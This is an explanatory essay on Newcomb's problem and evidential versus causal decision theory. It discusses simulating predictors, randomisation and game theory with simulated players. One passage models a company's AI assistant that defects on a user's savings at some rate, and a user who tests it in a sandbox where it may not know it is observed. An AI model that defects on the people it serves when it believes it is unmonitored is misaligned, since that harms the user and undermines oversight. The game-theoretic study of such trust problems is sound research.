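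With prizes of a million and a thousand, Alice should cooperate under EDT until her knowledge is equivalent to having seen about a thousand choices. The prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use has a much higher threshold, because Δ has to exceed 0.5. Someone who considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely (a = 1) has a Δ of only 1/3 and should defect. Setting a to 0.5 puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and raises Δ to exactly 0.5, where EDT favors neither option. An agent in that game should therefore cooperate only if it believes that it and its copy are rather decisive, with p close to 0 or 1.

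### One simulation, three simulations, or the setting itself

Recall Neal's population, in which half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. This time, suppose that people simply have these dispositions, and that you have no idea which is yours.

If a Predictor runs one simulation of you, with its own random draws, its prediction matches your choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Here m is 0.5 and the variance of p is 0.3² = 0.09, so Δ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

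This isn't very good for a flawless simulation, because the simulation's choice is also random. If your disposition is 0.8, the simulation still takes both boxes one time in five, and the Predictor then leaves the box empty even though you will probably one-box. Running three simulations and going with the majority removes some of the effect of this randomness. At p = 0.8, the probability that at least two of the three one-box is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, and at p = 0.2 it is 0.104. The prediction agrees with your choice 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of the time, and Δ is 0.475.

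A Predictor that runs no simulation but can tell which group you belong to does even better. As before, it is right 80% of the time, and Δ is 0.6. No number of simulations with separate draws can beat that, because running more of them averages out the randomness in the simulated choices but leaves your own choice just as random.

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, EDT recommends one-boxing against all three Predictors. Raising K to $500,000 makes the differences between them matter, because EDT then recommends one-boxing only if Δ exceeds 0.5.

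| Predictor's method | Agreement | Δ | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation | 68% | 0.36 | $680,000 | $820,000 |
| Majority of three | 73.8% | 0.475 | $737,600 | $762,400 |
| Identifies the group | 80% | 0.6 | $800,000 | $700,000 |

EDT now recommends one-boxing only against the last. The majority of three falls just short, but a majority of five would be enough, with 76.5% agreement and a Δ of 0.53.

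All three cases fit a more general version of the formula. If h(p) is the probability that the Predictor fills the box for someone with disposition p, then Δ is the covariance of p and h(p), divided by m(1 − m). For one simulation, h(p) = p, so the covariance is the variance of p.

So a less detailed Predictor can give you more reason to one-box than a perfect replica does. The replica copies your whole procedure, including its randomness, so it sometimes makes the less likely choice, but not on the same occasions as you.

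### Sharing the random numbers

A copy would make the same choice as you if it had the same random numbers. Computer programs usually get their "random" numbers from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. If a copy starts from the same seed as you, it makes the same draws and takes one box exactly when you do, so Δ is 1 even if you know that p is 0.5. The variance formula doesn't apply because it assumes that the draws are independent.

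In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, a mathematical treatment of EDT, Di Lavore and Román (2023) define a process as deterministic if it makes no difference whether you run it once and copy the output, or copy the input and run it twice. A coin toss is not deterministic in this sense, because two tosses can come out differently, while two copies of one toss's result always match.

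We can apply this test to a procedure with a known disposition p. If you run it once and copy the output, you get two one-boxers with probability p. If you run it twice with separate draws, you get two one-boxers with probability p². These are equal only when p is 0 or 1. The variance formula contains E[p²] because it describes two runs. For one run and a copied result, m should replace E[p²], and Δ becomes (m − m²)/(m(1 − m)) = 1.

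There are intermediate cases. Suppose that with probability c the copy uses the same draw as you, and otherwise it makes its own. Then

Δ = c + (1 − c) × Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

In the 0.8/0.2 population with c = 0.5, one simulation gives Δ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. That is enough for one-boxing even with $500,000 in the transparent box, and more than the 0.6 you would get from a Predictor who knows your group.

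A physical coin may work the same way in principle. Neal observes that a Predictor who simulates your thoughts in detail must also simulate your surroundings, which might include the coin you flip. If the simulated coin reliably lands the same way as the real one, you are in the same position as a program that shares its seed. Your choice is still random by any ordinary standard, but Δ depends on whether the simulation has access to the same source of randomness. Whether anybody could simulate a real coin that well is a separate question.

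Two instances of a language model with the same prompt share a disposition but usually sample their words separately, so they can choose differently. In August 2026, researchers reported training one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector usually got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each of 32 prompts, they sampled groups of 16 responses, scored each response by how its choice would fare on average against the others in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct, over 1,000 samples. On 130 benchmark questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing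 only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers attribute the shift to the scoring, because whenever the responses in a group differ, those that defect score above the average. If all 16 chose alike, there would be nothing to reinforce, so their explanation requires separate sampling, but the comparison within the group is what favors defection. They add that a model that knew its own probability of cooperating, or considered all probabilities equally likely, would defect at these payoffs under EDT too. They chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

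### Choosing the disposition

So far p has been outside your control. Suppose instead that you can set it by programming a device to take one box with probability p and letting the device decide. Once you know p, the result of your draw is no evidence about the result of a simulation's separate draw. But if a simulation goes through the same deterministic reasoning that led you to choose p, it chooses the same p, so your choice is evidence about the simulation's choice. Setting p is itself an act, so EDT can evaluate it in the usual way.

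If you and the simulation both use p, the expected payoff is

V(p) = h(p) × M + (1 − p) × K

where h(p) is again the probability that the Predictor fills the box. With a single simulation, h(p) = p, and V(p) = p × M + (1 − p) × K. Every extra percentage point of p brings in $10,000 from the opaque box and costs $10 from the transparent one. EDT therefore recommends p = 1. CDT treats the contents of the box as independent of your setting, so only the second term counts and it recommends p = 0. Randomising has not brought the two theories any closer.

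If the simulation's setting matches yours with probability s, and is otherwise unrelated to yours, increasing p still raises your expected winnings whenever s × M exceeds K. With the usual prizes, s has to exceed 0.001, the same threshold as for Δ.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point with a slightly different Predictor. In Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the Predictor works out the probability p that you will take one box, and then puts the million in the box with that same probability. There are three ways to get any money. You one-box and find the million with probability p², you two-box and find it with probability p(1 − p), and you two-box and get only the thousand with probability (1 − p)². The expected payoff is

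1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is V(p) for a single simulation. A commenter objected that a coin flip would still defeat the Predictor, since nobody can foresee the result with certainty. Aaronson agreed that the Predictor can't be right every time, but replied that it doesn't need to be. It needs only to know your probabilities. Neal remarks that the accuracy of such a Predictor can be as low as one half, which is what you get if you set p to 0.5.

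The device is only useful if you obey it, and a complete simulation also has to choose whether to obey. Suppose you have set p to 0.5 and the device tells you to take one box, but you feel like taking both. If you give in, that is evidence that the simulation also gives in when its own device says one box, which makes it less likely that the million is there. The variance formula gives zero for a known p, but this result applies only to the draw and not to the decision whether to follow it.

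If a Predictor knows your setting exactly and fills the box whenever p is above 0.5, as the Predictor does for people in the 0.8/0.2 population, then h(p) is 1 for every p above 0.5, and you have no reason to go much higher. If you set p to 0.51, you are certain of the million and have a 49% chance of the extra thousand, for an expected $1,000,490. This looks like a loophole, and the gain from it increases with the size of the smaller prize.

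Nozick stipulated in an endnote to his original paper that if you randomise, the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Any p strictly between 0 and 1 is then worth less than $1,000. Aaronson's rule also removes the incentive to randomise, but with a smaller penalty, since p = 0.51 is worth $510,490.

Neal considers Nozick's rule unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the box will be empty if the participant uses logarithms while deliberating. It is also unclear whether a participant who chooses by the digits of her phone number would count as randomising. Still, the rule keeps the original problem simple, and someone who wants to know whether to take one box or two might reasonably not want an answer that involves a probability such as 0.51.

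### Three simulations and eight cents

Neal prefers to let participants randomise and work out the consequences. He supposes that the Predictor can't measure a participant's brain perfectly, so it runs three simulations, with random variation to represent what it doesn't know, and predicts the majority choice. If the simulations were deterministic and identical, running more than one would be pointless. To simplify the calculation, he ignores every source of variation except deliberate randomising, so the participant and all three simulations one-box with the same probability p.

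The probability that at least two of the three simulations one-box is

h(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The expected payoff is h(p) × M + (1 − p) × K. Its slope is 6p(1 − p) × M − K, and at the best p this must be zero, which means

p(1 − p) = K/(6M) = 1/6000

This equation has two solutions. The larger is the maximum:

p = 1/2 + √(1 − 4/6000)/2 ≈ 0.999833

At this setting, the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08. A participant who always takes one box gets $1,000,000, so randomising gains her eight cents.

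The eight cents come from giving the participant a small chance, e = 1 − p, of taking both boxes. On average, this gains her K × e from the transparent box. She loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². When e is small enough, e² is negligible compared with e, so the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. With a single simulation, she loses the million whenever that simulation takes both boxes, so p = 1 is best.

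The gain is small because the transparent box holds so little. If it held $100,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain about $840. If it held $500,000, the best p would be about 0.908 and the gain about $22,000. More simulations also increase the gain. With the usual prizes and a majority of five simulations, the best p is about 0.994 and randomising gains nearly $4. As the number of simulations grows, the majority more reliably indicates whether p is above one half, and the gain approaches the roughly $500 available from the Predictor who knows your setting.

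At $500,000, with the same three simulations, EDT says that a member of the 0.8/0.2 population who doesn't know her group should take both boxes, while someone who can choose her own p should make one-boxing about 91% likely. These recommendations are consistent because the two people face different decisions. The first can't change her disposition, and her choice is only weak evidence of it because a single draw is mostly luck. The second chooses the disposition itself and expects the simulations to choose the same one.

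Neal also derives the best p from inside the situation. He assumes that a participant can't tell whether she is the real one or one of the simulations, that she gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4, and that even as a simulation she wants the real participant to get the money. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p), and in that case taking one box secures the million. The advantage of a draw that says one box over a draw that says two is therefore

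−(1/4) × K + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M

Setting this to zero gives the same p as before. At that setting she has no reason to regret the draw, whichever way it goes. The setting is also stable, because at a slightly higher p the expression would be negative and she would want to lower it. In Neal's treatment, EDT and CDT evaluate the draw identically, because her expectations about the others depend on the setting, which she knows, and not on how her own draw turned out.

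The result shows that the real and simulated participants can benefit from choosing differently. Neal thinks this refutes an idea behind some arguments for one-boxing, that they are one person who must always make the same choice. But the benefit depends on separate random draws. If the participant and all three simulations use the same seed, they always agree, so h(p) = p and the best setting is again p = 1. The example therefore refutes the idea for procedures that draw independently, but doesn't apply to exact copies that share everything.

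### Games in which one player can simulate another

A participant in Newcomb's problem never sees the simulation, but game theorists have also studied games in which one player can simulate another and respond to the result. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses all her savings and the company gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither side gains anything.

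Without simulation, Alice walks away in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own), because the assistant would probably defect. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. The assistant either doesn't know that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. If Alice always paid, the company would always make the assistant cooperate. But then she would be tempted to save the $7,000 and trust the assistant without simulating it, which would tempt the company to make it defect.

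In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time, and the company has the assistant defect 7% of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If simulating cost only $1,000, she wouldn't do it more often. Instead, the company would have the assistant defect only 1% of the time, because that rate would keep her indifferent between simulating and trusting.

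Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same thing happens quite generally when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, simulation then allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation helps only the simulator. In other games, it can harm both players if the simulated player will cooperate only when it can keep its intentions private.

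All of this assumes that Alice learns the assistant's actual choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if she learns only the probabilities. They call simulation that reveals the actual choice "pure-strategy" and simulation that reveals only the probabilities "mixed-strategy". Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against a robot that uses an internal random number generator to pick each move a third of the time. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the robot's next move, so she wins every game. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help her.

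If the robot's owner, Bob, instead chooses at random between three robots, one of which always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move. The two arrangements look the same from the outside, since each move comes up a third of the time in both. The variance formula measures how much of the uncertainty is about which disposition Alice faces, which is all of it with the three robots and none of it with the randomising robot.

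This makes mixed-strategy simulation much less useful for building trust. In the second paper's trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would gain more from one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice will still trust it when she sees that figure. He can lower the figure to 85% in the same way, at which point her expected profit from trusting is $2,000, just enough to cover the simulation. He can then go even lower, because she has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as the robot cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%.

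At that rate her expected profit from trusting is zero, so paying for the simulation was pointless. Alice's only sensible options are to trust blindly or walk away, and in the sole equilibrium she walks away, as she would have done without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. In such games, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than the equilibria without simulation.

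It can help if Alice can also choose partial trust, which yields $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob's robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. If Bob lowers its cooperation rate below about 88%, Alice will switch from full to partial trust, which leaves him worse off, so he stops there. In the resulting equilibrium, he mostly sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes partially trusts it without simulating it. Both make a profit if the simulation is cheap enough, as it is at $2,000.

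The 2024 paper also describes games where learning only the probabilities works better than learning the actual move, because the simulated player needs some privacy before it will cooperate. The paper proves that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation will help is NP-hard for games in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that settles every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

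None of these theorems requires EDT. When Alice looks at the robot before deciding, Bob's choice of robot affects what she does, so a follower of CDT would also take that effect into account.

Both players might also submit programs that can run each other. If each program only simulated its opponent, the simulations would never end. In one solution, due to Oesterheld, each program has a small probability of acting without simulating its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a broader class of these programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically, even if the opponents' code differs, so they are less brittle than programs that check the opponent's text.

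Cooper and colleagues' main results depend on whether the programs share a source of randomness. If they do, a "folk theorem" holds, meaning that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could have secured on its own. If the programs can only make separate random draws, they can still sustain many more equilibria than Oesterheld's original program could, but not the full range that programs able to read each other's source code can achieve.

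## Predictable choices that carry no evidence

A Predictor can be right nearly all the time without simulating anybody. Suppose 99 out of 100 people take one box, and the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but like the Predictor that Stalnaker imagined, it treats everyone alike. It fills the opaque box for two-boxers too, so Δ is zero.

### Accuracy from base rates

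Compare a Predictor who simulates each participant separately and is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Over 10,000 participants, the two have the same overall record:

| | Same forecast for everyone | Separate simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| One-boxers who find the million | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Two-boxers who find the million | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
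| Δ | 0 | 0.98 |
| V(one box) | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| V(both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

You would have to look at the results for one-boxers or two-boxers separately to tell these Predictors apart. If you have heard only that the Predictor is right 99% of the time, you don't know whether Δ is 0 or 0.98. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that this makes Newcomb's problem indeterminate, because "highly accurate" might refer only to the overall record. Neal replies that it's more natural to require accuracy about both kinds of chooser. That settles how to state the problem, but someone who has heard only the overall figure still can't work out Δ.

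Such a person can still use EDT. Let t be her credence that the Predictor runs separate simulations, and suppose her own choice gives her no evidence about this. Then Δ = 0.98t, and with the usual prizes EDT recommends one-boxing if t is above about 0.00102, or roughly one in a thousand. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) makes the related point that whether one-boxing is best depends on how much the player expects the Predictor's extra data to reduce its uncertainty about her decision.

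Δ can still be above zero when the Predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the Predictor estimates the proportion of people who would take one box, and fills the opaque box for every participant if it is more than half. Participants know that the proportion is either 0.8 or 0.2, but not which. If you think these are equally likely and consider yourself typical, your probability that the proportion is 0.8 should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if you take one box, and fall to 0.2 if you take both. So Δ is 0.6, even though the Predictor has never examined you.

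Everyone in this problem finds the same thing in the opaque box. The Predictor is right about all the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers, or the other way round. If you learned which of these was true, you would know what was in the box, and Δ would drop to zero. Your choice was informative about the box's contents only because you didn't know the base rate.

### One question on a game show

Knowledge of a common factor F *screens off* your choice from the prediction if, once you know F, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction. That is, P(prediction | choice & F) = P(prediction | F).

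*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) argues against two-boxers with a story that is also a good example here. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed the contestants on a game show. A single working parent notes that most people who pick one box win the million, picks one box, and wins it. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have just scoffed at the parent's choice. She tells the host that Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She reasons that the million is either there or not, takes both boxes, and goes home with $1,000.

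Neal objects that the student doesn't face a Newcomb problem. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she knows from her classmates that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. So she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. It might as well be transparent, and most advocates of EDT would take both boxes if they could see into them.

Suppose half the contestants are philosophy students, 99% of whom take both boxes, while 99% of the other contestants take one. Cassandra uses her single question to predict two-boxing for the students and one-boxing for everyone else. She is right about 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers. An observer who knows only the record would say Δ is 0.98. For the student, who knows the method, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the parent also knew the method, she would value one-boxing at $1,000,000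 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so under EDT she should take both boxes too.

Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just started her course after a career in military intelligence, and doesn't know what philosophers think about the problem. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what the others do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she might think that her unusual career makes her atypical. In that case Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting her choice.

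Real philosophers disagree more than the ones in the story. The online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. A Predictor who forecast two-boxing for all of them would be right about only 56% of those who chose either option, so Cassandra would need to ask more questions.

Viger and his co-authors also have a serious argument for one-boxing. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. A rational person's intentions are coherent over time, so her choice and the prediction have a common cause in her psychology. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. But a common cause isn't enough to make a choice informative to the person who makes it. In their own story, the student's choice and Cassandra's prediction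 have a common cause, but the student already knows what it is, so the choice gives her no new evidence about the prediction.

### An agent that predicts itself

The student knew a fact about her background. An agent can also know, or nearly know, what its own decision procedure will say.

Suppose you are a program, and the Predictor runs one simulation of you. Your shared procedure says either "one box" or "both boxes", and your credence that it says "one box" is c. As with the faulty twins, you and the simulation each have an independent 1% chance of a slip, which reverses the output. The prediction is therefore correct 98.02% of the time, whatever the value of c, but Δ depends heavily on c:

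| c | Chance that you slipped, if you take both boxes | P(simulation one-boxes), if you take one box | P(simulation one-boxes), if you take both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.0096 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.00097 |

At c = 0.99, there would be two equally good explanations for your taking both boxes. Either the procedure says "both boxes", in which case the simulation has almost certainly taken both too, or the procedure says "one box" and you slipped, in which case the simulation has almost certainly taken one. As c approaches 1, the second explanation becomes much more likely than the first. At c = 0.99999, if you took both boxes, you would be convinced that you had slipped and would still expect to find the million.

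The variance formula, Δ = Var(p)/(m(1 − m)), shows the same thing. Here p is 0.99 if the procedure says "one box" and 0.01 if it says "both boxes", so the variance of p is 0.9604 × c(1 − c). The denominator consists of this variance plus the part due to chance, which is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for either value of p. Hence

Δ = Var(p) / (Var(p) + 0.0099)

As you become more certain about your procedure, the variance shrinks but the 0.0099 stays the same. At c = 0.99999, the variance is about a thousandth of 0.0099 and Δ is below 0.001, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, which has an expected value about $31 higher. The recommendation switches when the probability you assign to your procedure outputting "both boxes" falls to about 1 in 97,000.

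Confidence alone wouldn't have this effect. If neither you nor the simulation could slip, Δ would be 1 at every value of c short of complete certainty. Even if you considered two-boxing extremely unlikely, doing it would still prove that the procedure's output was "both boxes".

The slips work like the cosmic rays in Soares and Fallenstein's example. An unexpected act is evidence of an accident that affected the agent but not its copy. Soares and Fallenstein call such correlations spurious. In their example, the ray may also have damaged the agent, so choosing the better option is evidence of that damage. A slip does no further harm, so its only effect is that EDT no longer has a reason to leave the $1,000.

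But an agent that follows EDT may not be able to stay so sure that it will take one box. At c = 0.99999, EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the agent notices this and knows that it follows EDT, it should become less sure that its procedure will output "one box". Once c has fallen to 0.9999, EDT recommends taking one box again.

### The tickle defence

Some of EDT's defenders have welcomed the effect of self-knowledge, because it could stop EDT from giving bad advice. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case due to the philosopher Huw Price, in which a pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate itself is harmless. Giving it up would be pointless, but EDT seems to recommend it, because eating chocolate is evidence that a migraine is coming. (The better-known smoking lesion has the same structure.)

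According to the *tickle defence*, the pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which they can notice before they decide. Suppose 100 people have the craving and 100 don't, and that 90 of those with the craving are in the state, compared with 10 of those without it. 90% of people with the craving eat chocolate, compared with 10% of people without it, and the state affects eating only through the craving.

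Then 82 of the 100 people who eat chocolate are in the state, compared with 18 of the 100 who don't. To an observer, eating chocolate is strong evidence of a coming migraine. But somebody who notices that she has the craving should be 90% sure that she is in the state, whether or not she eats chocolate. Refraining would give her no further evidence that she isn't in the state, so EDT allows her to eat the chocolate.

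Not every case involves a craving, but Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can always rely on knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Something about you must allow the Predictor to foresee your choice, and so is a common cause of the choice and the prediction. Eells assumes that, if you are rational, this cause can make you choose an act only by giving you beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. So if you know what you believe and want, and accept this account of how the common cause works, your choice gives you no further evidence about the cause or the prediction. Δ is then zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

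Neal points out that two people with the same beliefs and desires may still choose differently because they follow different decision rules. The common cause could be whatever makes one person follow EDT and another follow CDT. Eells denied that a common cause could affect which rule a *rational* person uses. This helps only if everyone involved has worked out the correct rule, and being sensible and trying to be rational doesn't guarantee that. As Neal says, the long debate over Newcomb's problem has made it quite clear that many people stay wrong about decision theory for decades, however carefully they think.

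Assuming that all participants are perfectly rational creates another difficulty. They would all make the same choice, so the Predictor could forecast it without any skill. Eells's conclusion would then be true, but only for the same reason that Δ was zero at the start of this section. Neal therefore excludes such a population from his definition of a Newcomb problem.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has a different reason for doubting that a common cause works through decision rules. In a realistic medical case, the cause would have the same effect on people who had never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal accepts this for the case Ahmed has in mind. But he finds it easy to imagine a population in which everyone knows about the correlation and has the same desires, so that only a difference in decision rules could explain why people choose differently.

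A simulation raises a further problem for Eells. Even if you know your beliefs, desires and decision rule, you may not have worked out which option the rule selects. Until you have, c could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and your choice is still informative about the choice of a copy with the same beliefs, desires and rule, because the copy will reach whatever answer you reach. Eells could reply that a perfectly rational agent would see immediately what follows from its beliefs and desires. That may be so, but it would turn his claim about introspection into a much stronger one about unlimited powers of calculation.

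Lewis agreed with Eells that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence them, or they may not be able to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that no normative theory, including CDT, is easy for real people to follow, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare theories, but it doesn't help a person with imperfect self-knowledge work out her own Δ.

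### Blackmail and self-knowledge

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that they think Eells's defence can't handle. A stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the program's source code, can predict its behaviour perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal. In two cases, the researcher then sends the program a letter asking for $100 million: if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The letter explains this arrangement without revealing which case has occurred.

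Once the program has the letter, paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A program that follows EDT therefore pays, although paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. Programs that pay get the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so they lose an average of $100.2 million, compared with only $0.6 million for programs that refuse.

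The assumption of perfect prediction is important here. Suppose instead that the researcher knows only what the program's code specifies, and that the program has a small chance of deviating from it. If the program is sure that its code specifies refusing, it can infer from the letter that there is a scandal. Paying would then be an error that cost another $100 million, so EDT recommends refusing. Self-knowledge therefore protects the program if the researcher can't foresee its errors. If the researcher can foresee them, paying remains perfect evidence that there is no scandal, as long as the program assigns paying a nonzero probability.

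### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, used self-knowledge in another way. He distinguished between deciding on an act and performing it, since something may go wrong in between. An act is *ratifiable* if, supposing you have finally decided on it, no other act has a higher expected utility. In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should choose a ratifiable act.

The program with the 1% slips can apply the test directly. If it has decided on one box, the simulation has almost certainly decided on one box too, and whether the program then slips makes no difference to that. The values are:

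| | Then takes one box | Then takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Has decided on one box** | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **Has decided on both boxes** | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. But if c is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $980,200 under ordinary EDT and two-boxing is worth $20,800. Jeffrey's test evaluates the acts as if c had reached 1 or 0, where there is no correlation.

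The test has this result only because the slips are independent. If the simulation makes exactly the same slips as the program, perhaps because they share their random numbers, then what the program *does* reveals more than what it decided. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 in both rows and taking both is worth $1,000, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable act. The test therefore doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT when the Predictor's simulation is good enough.

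In other problems, no option is ratifiable. *Egan and Agents* discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he very much doesn't want to die. If he decides to press it, he is probably a psychopath and would do better not to. If he decides not to press it, he is probably not a psychopath and would do better to press it. Jeffrey's test rejects both options, so Paul can't use it to choose.

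Soares and Fallenstein describe these proposals as letting an EDT agent reconsider after learning what it would otherwise have done. They judge the attempts largely unsuccessful so far.

### How deliberation changes the probabilities

Jeffrey thought that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the *end* of deliberation. While the agent is undecided, its choice may be evidence about the prediction. Once it has decided, it has almost nothing more to learn from the act itself. The remaining question is how the agent gets from one state to the other, and which act it will have settled on.

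The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this as a feedback loop. You start with some probability of taking both boxes. You evaluate the two acts using EDT and become more confident that you will perform whichever one looks better. This changes what you know about yourself, which may change the evaluations, so you evaluate the acts again. If P(million | one box) stays at 0.9 and P(million | both boxes) stays at 0.1, one-boxing always looks better, and you end up certain that you will take one box.

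Eells's argument implies that these probabilities won't stay fixed. Skyrms represented his idea by assuming that the gap between them, Δ, shrinks smoothly to zero as you become certain of either act. Suppose you start out undecided. One-boxing looks better, so your confidence in it grows and Δ shrinks. Just before you are certain, Δ reaches 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If you became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and your confidence in one-boxing would fall, so you stay there, almost certain of one-boxing. You end up taking both boxes only if you start out nearly certain of two-boxing.

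The self-prediction example behaves the same way. EDT favours one box for any value of c between about 0.00001 and 0.99999, so c rises to the upper figure and stays there. Below the lower figure, c falls to zero. A larger prize in the transparent box would stop the process sooner. With $500,000 in that box, Δ has to exceed 0.5, and c would stop at about 0.99.

Eells answered Skyrms with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to reach a decision and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences, so adding it makes a new decision theory. He also finds it unclear that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing.

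Huttegger's own solution is to question why deliberation should stop when the acts are equally good. When Skyrms's agent gets stuck, its choice is still correlated with the prediction, so it may still have something to learn about itself. Huttegger assumes that P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) keep converging as the agent deliberates, whichever act it is leaning towards, and stay equal once they meet. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but Δ eventually falls below the threshold, two-boxing looks better, and the agent becomes certain it will take both.

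In Huttegger's simplest model, P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) always add up to 1 and converge to 0.5. With the usual prizes, the agent starts moving toward taking both boxes only when these probabilities reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, by which point nearly all of the correlation must be gone. The agent ends up certain to take both boxes but gives even odds on the million, which is peculiar. Huttegger attributes this to the simplification. A more general version lets the two probabilities vary separately, and with a further assumption the agent ends up certain that the opaque box is empty.

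The model shows that EDT can reach two-boxing by a coherent process, but it assumes that Δ will disappear. Huttegger accepts that deliberation doesn't always uncover everything. The Predictor may know more than you do about how you make decisions, in which case your choice can remain informative until deliberation ends.

He thinks an agent in this position should feel uneasy. In his terms, you act with *integrity* if your choice depends only on your beliefs, your desires and a decision rule you endorse. If your choice would still give you evidence when you know all of these, you must believe that some hidden factor is influencing you. EDT and CDT therefore conflict only for agents who don't expect to be fully in control of what they do.

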